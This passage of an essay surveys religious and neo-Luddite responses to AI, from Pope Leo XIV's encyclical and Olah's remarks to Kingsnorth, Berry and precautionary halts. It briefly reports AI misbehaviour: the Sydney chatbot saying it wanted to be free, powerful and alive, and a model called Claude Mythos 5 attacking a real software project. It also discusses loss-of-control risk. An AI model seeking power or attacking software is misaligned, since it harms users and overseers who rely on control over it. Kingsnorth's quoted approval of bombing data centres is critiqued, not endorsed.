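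Olah asked for the Church's help with three questions: how poor countries can share in gains that a few rich ones collect if AI displaces workers on a very large scale, what a good life would look like for families surrounded by AI, and what these models are. He differed from the Pope on the third question. Leo states in paragraph 99 that AI systems have no experiences and feel neither joy nor pain. Olah said his team keeps finding internal states that "functionally mirror joy, satisfaction, fear, grief, and unease", and that he does not know what this means.

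Olah and Leo could both be right. An internal state might have some of the effects that fear has in a person, such as making a model more cautious, without anyone feeling afraid. A model that has learned from millions of human descriptions of grief would need some internal representation of grief to write about it well. But Olah treats the question of whether models feel anything as open, while Leo treats it as settled one paragraph after saying that nobody knows the internal processes of these systems. Häggström, in *Pope Leo XIV is concerned about AI*, sees some tension between the two paragraphs, though perhaps not a full contradiction.

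Some Catholics objected to Olah's presence. First Things' *Magnifica Humanitas, a Missed Opportunity?*, by a Catholic who lives in Silicon Valley, praises paragraph 99 as a basis for pastoral teaching but regards the invitation as a reward for Anthropic's courting of religious leaders. The writer fears that the companies will enjoy the Church's embrace while moving far faster than any patient dialogue can. Olah had asked for critics who would tell the companies when they were failing, and sharing a platform with a company makes such criticism at least a little more awkward.

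### Mathematics without experience

Leo also denies in paragraph 99 that AI systems understand what they produce. If he meant that they cannot do difficult intellectual work, events have proved him wrong. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI published in September a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents had found the solution in 88 hours. A proof that passes every check is valid even if AI produced it by imitation.

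Pope Leo says AI systems do not understand because they lack the emotional, relational and spiritual perspective through which people grow in wisdom. This argument is about inner experience, so no theorem can refute it. In the same paragraph, he grants that AI often surpasses human intelligence in speed and computing capacity.

Leo's appeal to experience fits some kinds of understanding much better than others. A doctor who has lost a child understands a bereaved mother in a way that no textbook could teach. It is much less clear that someone must have loved or suffered to understand why there are infinitely many prime numbers. A teacher would say that a student understands a proof if the student can explain it, answer objections to it and apply its central idea to a new problem. To deny that a machine that can do the same understands the proof, Leo would have to hold that all understanding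 requires experience.

The Daily Signal's *Pope Leo’s Message in Magnifica Humanitas* defends something like that stronger view with a thought experiment by the philosopher John Searle. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows a rulebook to answer written questions in Chinese, so well that people outside think he is fluent. He understands none of it, and Searle argued that a computer doesn't understand either, because it too only follows rules for handling symbols. Critics usually reply that the man is only one part of the room, and that the whole room might understand what he does not. The man's answers are perfect by assumption, so even if Searle was right, the thought experiment sets no limit on what a machine can do.

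The mathematical results count more against the earlier note. In it, the Vatican wrote that a logical and mathematical framework imposes "inherent limitations" on AI, and that human thought is a creative process that eludes programming. Insofar as these were predictions that machines would not produce original ideas, they have held up poorly.

### The silence about superintelligence

Even if everything in paragraph 99 is true, the safety argument is just as strong, because a machine can be dangerous without an inner life. Claude Mythos 5, for example, did not need to understand friendship to attack a real software project.

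Even so, Leo never discusses superintelligence or the risk that AI might cause human extinction. Häggström welcomes much of the encyclical but finds it bizarre that such a wide-ranging document leaves this out. He suspects paragraph 99 explains the omission, because someone who thinks AI only imitates intelligence can easily assume it will never challenge humanity's position.

Transformer's *What the Pope got wrong* (2026) compares the encyclical to a 2022 AI ethics paper and finds it softer than the 2025 note. It also criticizes Leo for offering retraining as a remedy for unemployment, which would do little for workers if AI took most jobs. Paolo Benanti, a Vatican adviser and one of several clergy who signed a 2025 statement on superintelligence, had earlier used stronger language in Transformer than the Pope used in the encyclical.

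The omission might have a theological cause, since Christians expect history to end with the return of Christ, which is hard to reconcile with extinction by machine. That is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because paragraph 103 of the Vatican's earlier note mentioned the need to stop humanity from spiralling into self-destruction. Olah, who also spoke at the launch, did not mention extinction or loss of control either.

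A reviewer in UnHerd (2026) liked the letter's independence from the industry and called it extremely sensible. The reviewer shares the labour critics' suspicion that the industry's dire warnings are publicity. But the Vatican had discussed existential risk the year before without promoting any company's product.

### Who chooses a machine's morality

In paragraph 104, Leo denies that AI is neutral. He wants people to ask what view of human beings and society its designers have built into its data and models. For example, a program might rank job applicants by their resemblance to a firm's past employees. If the firm rarely hired women who had taken years off to raise children, the program will place such women near the bottom, and the ranking will look objective because a computer produced it.

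Paragraph 107 applies this thought to alignment, which Leo describes as the moralization of machines. He argues that making machines more moral is not enough if a few people decide what counts as moral. He wants everyone to be able to discuss the ethical frameworks openly and hold them to shared standards of justice. Otherwise, he warns, whoever is in charge of AI will build their own idea of right and wrong into it, as a kind of "invisible infrastructure". For example, if millions of people asked the same chatbot whether to move a confused father into a nursing home, a company that had trained it to favour independence over family duty, or the reverse, would influence all those families, mostly without their knowledge.

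Leo uses "alignment" here to mean giving AI good values, whereas safety researchers often mean getting it to adopt any intended goal. Even if a parliament agreed on an excellent moral code, developers might not know how to train a model to follow it. But if the researchers succeed, Leo's problem becomes more serious, because reliable control over a powerful system is more valuable to whoever has it. Häggström praises paragraph 107 and counts the concentration of power among the central issues.

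The remedies in the letter are mostly political. In paragraph 106 Leo asks for prudence, rigorous evaluation and, at times, a slower pace in adopting AI. In paragraph 107 he wants political involvement that can slow things down, so that communities can still take part and ask questions. In paragraph 110 he calls for "disarming" AI, by which he means freeing it from a mentality of armed competition that he finds in the economy as well as in war. According to NPR's *Pope Leo reminds us of the value of our shared humanity*, he told the audience at the launch that he had chosen the strong word to attract attention. In paragraph 200 he also calls for a shared framework, including at the international level, to curb the technological arms race.

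Safety campaigners could support nearly all of this, but many of them want to slow the development of more powerful systems, whereas paragraph 106 concerns adoption. A company that trained a dangerous model and kept it in its own laboratory would not be adopting anything too fast, but according to the safety argument, the danger might already have begun.

### An obedient machine and an anti-human view of life

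Pope Leo writes that the technocratic paradigm, which AI amplifies, threatens to make an anti-human vision seem normal, in which a full life means having more, reducing weakness, removing uncertainty and controlling everything. This worry would remain even if developers solved alignment and the public chose the AI's values. A perfectly obedient system could spread the vision better than a faulty one, because people would have fewer reasons to stop using it. The Vatican had earlier quoted the French writer Georges Bernanos, who feared the multiplication of machines less than the growing number of people who learn from childhood to want only what machines can give.

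In paragraph 34 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican argues that treating human and artificial intelligence as nearly the same thing may lead people to value one another for the work they can perform. By that standard, a good machine would be worth more than an unconscious patient or a frail old woman. The Church holds instead that every person has the same dignity, whatever they can do, because God created them in his image.

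Someone can consistently believe that an AI is cleverer than every human being and that all human beings have equal worth. The Vatican's claim is about what people tend to do, and it is plausible at least in economic life, where pay and status already depend heavily on performance. Fukuyama had a similar fear about enhanced people.

A safety researcher would probably answer that survival comes first, because if machines destroyed humanity, no one would be left to hold a view of life. The Church can agree that survival matters enormously and still deny that it is enough. This difference helps to explain a remark by the Jesuit theologian Michael McCarthy about the encyclical, which is mostly about what people are for. Boston College quotes him as saying he was most struck by how little of it concerned AI as such.

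First Things makes the opposite complaint, that Leo was too gentle about machines that imitate affection. In paragraph 100 he grants that artificial words of advice, empathy, friendship and even love can at times be "genuinely helpful". The reviewer calls this incredibly damaging, and points to users whose reliance on chatbots ended in psychosis or suicide. The harm is real, but Leo says only that such words sometimes help, as they would if a chatbot persuaded a lonely man to ring his sister. In paragraph 63 of its earlier note, the Vatican draws a more useful distinction, welcoming AI that helps people form genuine connections with each other and warning against AI that replaces those connections.

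### Transhumanism and the value of limits

Leo sees transhumanism and posthumanism as the purest form of the anti-human vision (paragraphs 115 to 117). He thinks they have a following in some centres of technological power, though he does not treat them as one organised doctrine. He draws on the International Theological Commission's *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* (2026), a study of the same movements published in March. According to Mares (2026), the Commission warned that people who put total trust in technology may replace the living God with a "virtual God".

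In a footnote to *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican argues that transhumanism and posthumanism both see the body as an obstacle, when it is an inseparable part of the person. This is a fair criticism of anyone who hopes to leave the body behind and live as software. It hardly fits a transhumanist who wants two hundred healthy years, since that person apparently values having a body and wants to maintain it.

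Leo's own answer, in paragraphs 118 to 122, is that limits are part of human flourishing and that people grow through them. In paragraph 99 he contrasts machine learning with the growth of people who make mistakes, forgive and stay faithful, which suggests how limits help people grow. Someone who never failed would give others nothing to forgive, and if they could not fall ill or grow old, they would need other people much less and their friends would have to give up little to be loyal.

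The argument that weakness helps people grow could excuse a lot of neglect, since it might seem to give doctors a reason to leave some weaknesses untreated. In paragraph 12, Leo asks people to accept human limits without seeing them as errors to correct, which, taken literally, would rule against wearing glasses.

Leo cannot mean this literally, because in paragraph 4 he credits technology with greatly improving human life, and NPR reports that he welcomes what AI can do for medicine. In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican rejoices that technology has remedied countless evils and describes doctors and nurses as taking part in God's work of healing. It also says that people can learn much from an illness, but this gives nobody a reason to prolong one, and a man who learned patience from having cancer would still be right to want treatment.

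Ageing is a harder case, because curing its diseases one by one would gradually remove a limit that nobody used to regard as a disease. Bostrom and Ord would ask why the present human lifespan should be the right one. Leo's best reply is that the good comes from having limits, wherever they lie. People who lived to two hundred would still be mortal, fallible and dependent on each other. Genesis gives Methuselah 969 years without suggesting that he was any less human. But this reply gives Leo an argument against the wish to escape every limit and almost none against slower ageing. He would need another reason, such as fairness to the poor, to oppose a particular treatment.

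The Church also wants people to become more than they are. In paragraphs 127 and 128, Leo presents grace as the true "more than human". In Catholic teaching, grace is God's free help, which lets people share in God's own life. The idea is much older than transhumanism, and Dante invented a verb for it, *trasumanar*, to describe his ascent into heaven. Unlike enhancement, which people make or buy, believers receive grace as a gift, and a dying or disabled person can receive it as fully as an athlete.

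Catholics would say that the Church can promise eternal life and still tell people to accept that they are finite. The life they hope for is communion with God, and centuries of extra time would not bring them any closer to it. This is consistent, but it gives an atheist no reason to turn down the extra time. The claim that people need weakness and dependence to love one another does not rely on heaven, so an atheist can weigh it against the value of a longer life.

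### How far the Church is Luddite

Leo does not propose dismantling any technology, and Mind Matters (2026) stresses that he calls for discernment, not a moratorium. *Pope Leo XIV Takes on Silicon Valley* (DiResta, Hale and Patja, 2026) discusses reading the letter as opposition to centralised power rather than to technology. Many people who work with computers liked the letter. The software developer Simon Willison called it some of the clearest writing he had seen on its subject (*Notes on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical on AI*, 2026). Catholics involved with AI praised it in the National Catholic Register's *'A Hopeful Document'* (2026).

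The letter is fairly Luddite in the historical sense, since the knitters of Arnold also judged a machine by what it did to people and wanted a say in its use. Leo would let communities slow a technology down, and he agrees with Glendinning that technologies carry the values of the people who design them. Unlike her, he treats AI as something people can still direct towards the common good. The Catholic Herald (2026) is less confident, and asks who will listen to him and whether any response can now change the direction of events.

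On work, the Church asks for more than most Luddites did. In paragraphs 69 and 70 of *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican argues that technology should not increasingly replace human work, because work provides more than income. It also lets people grow, express themselves and take part in society. Much of the objection would therefore remain even if every displaced worker received a generous pension. Häggström thinks Leo has not properly considered whether society should organise itself around wage labour once machines can do the work. Many people already find purpose in unpaid activities such as raising children, singing in choirs or looking after their neighbours.

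## Paul Kingsnorth's case for refusing AI

Paul Kingsnorth, an English novelist and essayist who lives in rural Ireland, shares Pope Leo XIV's belief that people need limits, but has little hope that governments or companies will set any. He wants people to set their own, and says he will never use an AI. His reasons have more to do with what technology does to people's lives and souls than with whether humans can control the machines.

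### From Dark Mountain to the Orthodox Church

Kingsnorth was a road protester at 21 and spent years in the environmental movement, but became disillusioned with it. In 2009 he and Dougald Hine published *The Dark Mountain Manifesto*, which attacked three "myths" that they thought underpinned civilisation: progress, the central importance of human beings, and their separation from nature. The manifesto was a call to other writers. Kingsnorth later said he wanted work that faced the destruction of the Earth without false hope or longing for an apocalypse.

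Kingsnorth later read Theodore Kaczynski. In *Dark Ecology*, he wrote that Kaczynski's arguments were familiar, but put so clearly that he worried reading them might change his life.

Religion did change it. In *The Cross and the Machine* (2021), an essay for First Things, Kingsnorth explains that he came to see climate change and mass extinction as signs of a spiritual sickness that politics and technology could not cure. He thought the damage came from refusing limits, that people learn from their culture which limits to respect, and that every lasting culture has had a spiritual core. He looked for one in Zen Buddhism and then in Wicca, a modern form of pagan witchcraft. In January 2021 he joined the Romanian Orthodox Church and was baptized in the freezing River Shannon.

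His views changed less than this list of religions suggests. In 2009 he and Hine wrote that humans are not the point of the planet, while his 2025 book, *Against the Machine*, is subtitled *On the Unmaking of Humanity*. But both times he was attacking the belief that people may remake the world, and now themselves, however they like.

### What "the Machine" means

*Against the Machine* grew out of essays that Kingsnorth began publishing online in 2021. The book isn't mainly about AI. Repp, in *Against the Machine by Paul Kingsnorth*, found as much in it about cars, smartphones and lawnmowers. A passage that jsehrett quotes in *Why Do We Build the "Machine"?* defines the Machine as "a tendency within us, made concrete by power and circumstance". Roughly, it is the desire to control everything, together with the money, state power and technology through which people have acted on that desire.

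In *Is artificial superintelligence the Antichrist?* (Sayers, 2025), an interview for UnHerd, Kingsnorth says the Machine uproots "the four Ps": people, place, prayer and the past. Consumerism, ideology and technology replace them. One of his examples is a café where customers have to scan a code to see the menu. They no longer need to speak to a waiter, the system works the same way in every city, and anyone without a smartphone is a nuisance. The loss is trivial by itself, but Kingsnorth compares modern people to fish in a net that tightens too gradually for them to feel it.

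Kingsnorth's idea of the Machine is very broad. In *The Cassandra of 'The Machine'*, published in The New Atlantis, Charles Carman lists cities, capitalism, ancient Egypt and Thomas Aquinas among the things Kingsnorth connects with it. Carman also points out that if ambition and the desire for control are marks of the Machine, nobody is free of it. This breadth is a practical problem as well as a philosophical one, because an idea that covers both lawnmowers and superintelligence gives people little help in deciding which to resist first.

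Carman still thinks Kingsnorth may be right. He compares Kingsnorth to a woman in an Agatha Christie story who suspects that someone is slowly poisoning her, and whom Hercule Poirot believes too late. But she has evidence, because she feels better whenever a certain person is away. Kingsnorth could look for similar evidence by asking whether people who give up their smartphones for six months become less lonely. City Journal's reviewer complains that Kingsnorth has no interest in data.

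### "The Universal" and the extinction estimates

Kingsnorth's main essay on AI is "The Universal" (2023), which became a chapter of the book. The shortened version in The Free Press begins with Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot that told a journalist it wanted to be free, powerful and alive. To Kingsnorth, the transcript reads like some being struggling to be born. He then quotes the journalist Ezra Klein, who found that many AI developers felt a responsibility to "usher" a new form of intelligence into the world, and asks who is being ushered in.

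Kingsnorth turns for an answer to Rudolf Steiner, an Austrian mystic who predicted in 1919 that Ahriman, a cold and calculating spirit of matter, would take physical form. He rejects Steiner's theology but finds the picture useful. He suggests that the internet is the nervous system, and computers the body, of something whose mind is still developing. In a sequel, *The Neon God*, he calls this a "summoning" like Faust's.

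It is hard to tell how literally he means it. He told Sayers that he believes in external forces of evil, but said this was an intuition he wasn't trying to prove. He did not know whether the mind was the Antichrist, something demonic or something people could make, and he doubted people could create a mind at all.

The evidence for a summoning is thin. Developers train chatbots on enormous amounts of human writing, including many stories about machines that long to escape, so a chatbot asked what it would do without rules can easily write another such story. Sydney's behavior showed that Microsoft had poor control of its product, which is worrying whether or not a spirit was involved. "Usher" was Klein's word for what the developers had told him, so it reveals little about what they believe.

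Kingsnorth also reports that over half of those developing AI put the chance that it will lead to human extinction at 10% or more. He took this from a talk by Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the Center for Humane Technology. The figure almost certainly comes from a 2022 survey by the research group AI Impacts, in which the median answer to one such question was 10%. But the survey went to researchers who had published at two academic conferences, and most did not reply. The question also covered humanity's permanent loss of power, not just extinction. The survey shows that the fear is common among experts, but not that half of the people building AI share it.

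His argument does not need the estimate, since even a perfectly obedient AI could replace the neighbour, the priest and the village shop.

The estimate also helps him answer readers who think he is a crank, and he told Sayers that the warnings were not coming only from "weirdos like me". It raises the question of why people would build something that they think might kill everyone. He finds economic growth and efficiency inadequate as answers, which lets him propose a spiritual one. But a developer who expects a rival to build the machine anyway may decide that it would be safer to build it first. That reasoning, together with money, curiosity and the hope of curing diseases, can explain the decision without Ahriman.

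Kingsnorth uses the researchers' risk estimate without the reasoning behind it, which concerns training and mistaken goals. He could accept that reasoning too, since a spiritual danger and an engineering failure can coexist. But if he takes the estimate seriously, he needs a remedy that would reduce the risk.

### Cooked and raw abstention

Kingsnorth's remedy comes from *ascesis*, the Christian practice of self-discipline. He describes two degrees of it, "cooked" and "raw". Crisis Magazine's *Against the Machine?* (2025) traces the terms to the political scientist James C. Scott.

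Cooked ascetics choose limits and keep to them. Kingsnorth has no smartphone, refuses to scan codes, avoids satellite navigation and voice assistants, and turns off his computer at weekends. He and his wife moved to Ireland, where they could afford a little land, and they teach their children at home. He still writes online, and admits that shopping, banking and parking are getting harder without the internet.

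Raw ascetics smash their phones, sell their laptops and form communities with others who have done the same. Kingsnorth suspects that only raw asceticism would be enough if the danger is spiritual, because moderate users would still be helping to build their own replacement.

He also associates the raw ascetic with bombing data centres. When Sayers pressed him, he said that bombing them would be a good idea if they were developing superhuman AI, and that destroying a technology which would destroy life can be justified if nobody is harmed. That condition is very hard to meet, because data centres have staff and hospitals may depend on their computers. But he conceded that someone would rebuild them unless people learned to see differently. He then asked himself whether people should bomb data centres, learn to see differently or do both, and answered, "Probably both, but I don't know."

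In the same interview, Kingsnorth called Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, a kind of Silicon Valley Kaczynski. The comparison is unfair because Yudkowsky was asking states to act, not individuals with explosives. In a 2023 essay for Time, he asked governments to agree on a worldwide halt and to be willing to enforce it with air strikes on rogue data centres.

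### Wendell Berry's test for a new tool

Kingsnorth advises drawing lines but doesn't say where. Wendell Berry, a Kentucky farmer and writer, was much more precise. As Hoyt notes in *Is AI the Anti-Christ?*, Kingsnorth edited a collection of Berry's essays.

In *Why I Am Not Going To Buy A Computer* (1987), Berry explains that he writes by hand in daylight, and that his wife types the pages on a 1956 typewriter and marks whatever seems wrong. He sets nine standards for any new tool in his own work:

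1. It should cost less than the tool it replaces.
2. It should be at least as small in scale.
3. Its work should be clearly and demonstrably better.
4. It should use less energy.
5. If possible, it should run on some form of solar energy, such as the strength of a human body.
6. A person of ordinary intelligence should be able to repair it, given the right tools.
7. Its owner should be able to buy it and have it repaired as near home as possible.
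8. It should come from a small, privately owned shop that will take it back for repairs.
9. It should not replace or disrupt anything good that already exists, including family and community relationships.

Suppose a novelist has a friend who reads each chapter and marks the mistakes and the boring parts, and she is thinking of using an AI writing assistant instead. The friend costs her an occasional dinner, so the assistant fails the first standard if it needs a subscription, though it would pass if it replaced a paid editor. It meets part of the third standard because it can flag in seconds that a character's eyes have changed colour, but it is harder to show that the finished novel is better. Berry said he would speak of computers more respectfully once somebody had used one to write something demonstrably better than Dante.

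The assistant runs in distant data centres owned by large companies, so it fails Berry's standards on scale, energy, distance and coming from a small shop. A model that she could download and run on her own laptop would do better on some of these. Both kinds fail the sixth standard, on repair. A typist can free a stuck key, but even a model's developers can't simply replace the part that gives bad advice. They have to retrain the model and test whether the fault has gone. Berry wanted people to be able to repair their tools so that they would depend less on corporations. Safety researchers also worry that models are hard to repair, but their reason is that a fault nobody can correct could be dangerous.

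The ninth standard matters most here because the friend may stop reading the chapters. This is more likely if the product is more reliable, as with the companion for old people who live alone.

When Harper's reprinted the essay, readers wrote in to object. One mocked Berry for having found a low-tech, energy-saving device called "Wife". Another said that computers would free spouses from unpaid typing to do their own work. Berry replied that his wife might enjoy the work and might not be doing it for nothing. Berry had a right to resent the insult, but the second reader had found a weakness in the ninth standard. People may disagree about whether an existing arrangement is good, and the person who benefits from it shouldn't be the only judge.

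A third reader said that the clear winner under Berry's rules was the quill pen. The typewriter would indeed have struggled to pass them when it was new. But Berry offered the rules as standards for his own work, and argued only that people who think a technology does damage should limit their use of it. He has been consistent. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why Wendell Berry is still not going to buy a computer* reported in 2019 that he had neither a computer nor a smartphone.

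### Amish rules

The Old Order Amish of North America make this kind of choice together. Local congregations set their own rules, judging a device largely by whether it will draw families and neighbours apart. Many forbid a telephone in the house but allow one in a shed shared by several families, so that people can call a doctor without the phone interrupting dinner. Many let members ride in a car but not own one. Their numbers have roughly doubled every twenty years, mainly because families are large and most children stay. Their example is good evidence against the claim that technology develops by a logic nobody can resist. It also shows that selective use requires strong social ties, since the Amish share a faith and may shun baptised members who break the rules. In *Life with the Machines*, Harber calls them perhaps the only real example of raw ascetics. But the Amish hire drivers and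 go to hospital, which makes them closer to cooked ascetics, though they set their limits as a community.

### Nostalgia, medicine and food

The reviewer for City Journal, a free-market think tank's magazine, admires Kingsnorth's style and finds him persuasive about people's need for roots, but accuses him of "nostalgia for the mud" and of romanticising peasants whose lives were mostly hardship. The Spectator's *Will we ever stop predicting the end of civilisation?* adds that some of the prophecies he relies on are over a century old, and asks how long readers must wait before judging them.

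Kingsnorth told Sayers that every period of history had the usual human problems, and that it is a mistake to call any period perfect. He claims that most earlier cultures had the four Ps and that modern people are losing them. This is a fair answer to the charge of nostalgia, because someone can miss village life without wanting its infant mortality back. It does not answer The Spectator's criticism, because his warning gives no date or measure by which it could be proved wrong.

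The objection about medicine and food is harder for him to answer. City Journal's reviewer lists clean water, cancer treatment, dentistry and refrigeration, and asks which medical advances Kingsnorth would give up. Dawn's *Humanity Against the Machine* adds longer lives and less extreme poverty to the list of benefits. In *Against The Machine*, Perlot thinks billions of people would die if Kingsnorth got his way. The danger is real, because a large share of the world's population eats food grown with synthetic fertiliser, which factories make from natural gas.

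Kingsnorth grants that modernity has produced good and useful things, but asks what people lost in exchange. He has no plan to close the factories. He expects no popular revolution, and wants people to build small communities at the edges of a culture that he thinks has already collapsed. Perlot's charge therefore doesn't apply to him, but only because he expects few people to follow him. Giving up AI would also be much easier than giving up fertiliser, at least for now, since people grew food and treated cancer before chatbots existed. That will change if hospitals come to rely on AI to read scans, and someone who has promised never to use it may then have to break that promise or go without a diagnosis.

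Harber asks how many people can afford to buy land and live off it. The Metropolitan Review's *Against Doom* argues that a Christian book should offer more hope. Kingsnorth does have an unusual kind of hope. He told Sayers that for a Christian even the coming of the Antichrist is good news, because everything gets sorted out afterwards.

### Refusal does not stop anyone from building

Personal refusal works best against harms that come from using a technology, such as spending every evening scrolling on a smartphone. It works less well when the harm depends on what other people do. A teenager who gives up her phone, for example, may lose touch with friends who keep theirs. A community that gives up phones together can largely solve that problem, as the Amish have.

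Neither remedy works against a system that escapes human control. If a superintelligence caused human extinction, it would kill the Amish and Kingsnorth's family in Ireland along with its most enthusiastic users. Safety researchers therefore think that abstention protects nobody from a dangerous system. They want to make the systems safe, or to have governments stop everyone from building them. Kingsnorth wrote in "The Universal" that no moratorium would ever come.

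Kingsnorth replies that the Machine is a way of seeing, so only people who see differently can end it, and those who set no limits for themselves will be drawn into it. Refusal could have some wider effect, since people who do without AI keep skills that others lose and might be readier to vote for limits on it. But more than a billion people use AI, so losing a few thousand customers would hardly affect a company. Changing how a whole civilisation sees the world would probably take generations, which may be too long if the estimate he quotes is anywhere near right.

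## Calls to halt a technology as a precaution

Some critics have asked governments to stop a technology for everyone, including the people who want it. These critics usually appeal to the precautionary principle, which campaigners applied to pollution and pesticides long before anyone applied it to AI. Paul Kingsnorth, another critic, doubts that governments will ever stop AI.

### Hans Jonas on forecasts of doom

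The German-born philosopher Hans Jonas gave precaution its best-known philosophical defence in *The Imperative of Responsibility*, published in German in 1979. He argued that when a technology could threaten humanity's existence, people should give forecasts of doom more weight than forecasts of bliss, though he did not claim that doom was more likely. A society that ignores a true warning may not survive to learn from the mistake, while one that heeds a false warning misses an improvement it can often have later.

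Jonas also thought modern technology removes the usual protection against error. Evolution makes small changes over a very long time, so one bad change rarely ruins everything. Engineers make large changes quickly, and people may already depend on an invention by the time its harm appears.

He allowed one exception. A leader may risk a nation's existence in a war if the alternative is destruction, but nobody may stake humanity's existence on the hope of making life better. By this rule, a company can't justify the risk of superintelligence by promising that it will make everyone rich. The company would have to show that humanity faces a terrible evil that only superintelligence can prevent.

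Anyone can forecast doom, which is a problem for Jonas's rule. Kirkpatrick Sale did so in 1995 and lost a $1,000 bet on it. If the mere possibility of disaster were enough to justify a halt, anyone with enough imagination could stop any invention. People therefore also have to ask how the disaster would happen and what evidence supports each step. The AI safety argument is better supported on these points than most forecasts of doom, though the support is stronger for some steps than for others.

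### Weak and strong precaution

The Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992, contains a weak form of the precautionary principle. It states that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against environmental harm. Under this version, a minister who suspects that a pesticide is killing bees may restrict it before the evidence is conclusive, but she doesn't have to, and she can still consider the cost.

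In 1998, a group of scientists, lawyers and campaigners wrote a much stronger form of the precautionary principle at the Wingspread conference centre in Wisconsin. The Wingspread statement calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if cause and effect are not fully established, and it puts the burden of proof on the activity's proponents. A pesticide company, for example, would have to show that its product is safe for bees. This version, which is close to what neo-Luddites want, also drops the Rio Declaration's requirements that the damage be serious or irreversible and that the measures be cost-effective.

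The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that the strong form of the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every option, including doing nothing, because every option carries some risk. A country that refuses nuclear power may burn more coal, whose smoke kills people. Withholding a drug until its maker proves it safe protects some patients, while others die waiting. Sunstein thought the principle seems to give clear advice only because people notice the dangers of new things and overlook those of familiar ones.

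A defender can answer that leaving things alone is not an "activity", so nobody has to justify it. This makes the advice clear again, but it assumes that the present state of affairs is acceptable, which the patients waiting for the drug would dispute.

The precautionary principle is better when limited to irreversible catastrophes, and Sunstein himself accepted a version of this limit. In 2006, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner worked out conditions for using the narrower principle. People should choose the option with the least bad worst outcome when nobody can estimate the probabilities reliably, some options could realistically end in an unacceptable disaster, and people care relatively little about the extra gains from a gamble.

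Critics of an AI halt reply that refusing AI could also end in catastrophe. Human Progress, a website run by the libertarian Cato Institute, makes this case using Nick Bostrom's comparison of invention to drawing balls from an urn, where a black ball is a technology that destroys whoever invents it. The physicist David Deutsch answered that every white ball, or beneficial invention, reduces the number of black ones, because knowledge protects people. The dinosaurs, for example, died out because they had no defence against asteroids.

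Deutsch is right that knowledge protects people, but it doesn't follow that they need superintelligence soon. Humans have survived for roughly 300,000 years, so natural disasters that could kill everyone must be rare, and fifty more years without superintelligence would add very little risk from them. People also began developing asteroid defences without it. Engineered diseases support Deutsch's case better, since that danger may grow during those fifty years.

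A halt to AI also differs from most precautionary bans in that it has to cover every country that could build superintelligence. A pesticide ban protects a country's own bees whatever its neighbours do, but giving up superintelligence makes a country no safer if a rival builds it. Three proposals show how hard it is to design a halt that people can enforce and eventually end.

### Bill Joy's proposal to give up three fields

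Bill Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, proposed giving up the dangerous parts of genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of atoms and molecules). Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, insisted that he was not a Luddite, though he saw some merit in a passage by Kaczynski about dependence on machines.

Joy feared engineered germs and microscopic robots because they could copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large facilities, but he expected the new dangers to require only knowledge, so one angry person might cause destruction that had once taken a state. He thought defences would be as dangerous as the threat, since a nanotechnological "immune system" for the planet might attack the living things it was meant to protect. He concluded that people would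 have to limit their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

Bill Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to abandon biological weapons without waiting for other countries to do the same. The weapons were hard to create but easy to copy, so creating them would have helped its enemies. The same reasoning fits AI quite well, because training a leading model is very expensive but a thief can copy the finished file cheaply.

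Joy took on the burden of proof himself, mainly by describing what self-copying machines could do and by citing estimates such as the philosopher John Leslie's, which put the risk of human extinction at 30% or more. Such figures are informed guesses and weak support for closing large parts of three sciences. Joy wanted inspectors to check laboratories and computer networks, under a system like the one for biological weapons but far larger. That was a poor model, because the biological weapons convention has no inspectors to catch violators such as the Soviet Union. Scientists would also take an oath and report colleagues who broke it. He set no condition for lifting the halt.

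The transhumanist Ray Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, accepted most of Joy's fears but rejected his remedy. He pointed out that nanotechnology is the result of thousands of projects that all make things smaller, so there is no single programme to close. He quoted and agreed with Kaczynski on how the good and bad parts of technology depend on one another. He argued that a broad ban would deny treatment to people with cancer and drive the work underground, where only terrorists would have the deadly expertise.

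Kurzweil preferred what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment. Engineers would agree, for example, not to build devices that can copy themselves in the natural environment. Any self-copying device would have to fetch its instructions from a secure central computer, which could withhold them. This rule is easier to defend than Joy's because it forbids only the dangerous feature, not the rest of the field.

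He was too confident about defences. His evidence was that programmers have learned to fight computer viruses, which do less than a thousandth as much harm as computers do good. But programmers learned from attacks that nearly everyone survived, and they could not have learned the same way from a virus that killed most of its victims in the first week.

His warning about underground work applies less to AI, since the data centres that train the leading systems are hard to hide. That difference would disappear if better methods let people train dangerous systems on ordinary computers.

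### The nanotechnology moratorium

The ETC Group, a Canadian organisation that campaigns on technology and corporate power, made a more limited proposal in *The Big Down* (2003). It called on governments to stop commercial production of new nanomaterials immediately and begin a worldwide assessment of them. Companies were already putting particles less than a ten-thousandth of a millimetre across into sunscreens, tennis rackets and bandages. Regulators did not test these particles separately if they had already approved the same substance in larger grains.

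That gap mattered because very small particles can behave differently than larger ones of the same material. Ordinary grains of titanium dioxide make sunscreen white, but tiny grains are transparent and can be much more reactive. ETC Group's *No Small Matter II* (2003) cites a 1997 experiment in which particles from shop-bought sunscreens damaged the DNA of human cells in the laboratory.

The ETC Group found three animal studies with conflicting results on carbon nanotubes, which are tiny hollow cylinders of pure carbon. Researchers in Warsaw thought the tubes were probably harmless, a NASA team found them more toxic than the quartz dust that scars miners' lungs, and DuPont's scientists found them less toxic than quartz. None of the teams had followed the animals for more than 90 days. Under the Rio rule, this uncertainty would have allowed governments to act. Following the Wingspread statement,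 the group concluded that nobody should sell the particles or handle them in a laboratory until there were rules for doing so safely.

Critics objected that scientists could not prove the particles safe without working with them. The group replied that the halt need not last long. Once researchers had agreed on safe laboratory practices and governments had adopted them, with monitoring and reporting, laboratory work could resume. The group also wanted a treaty under which an international body would evaluate new technologies in general.

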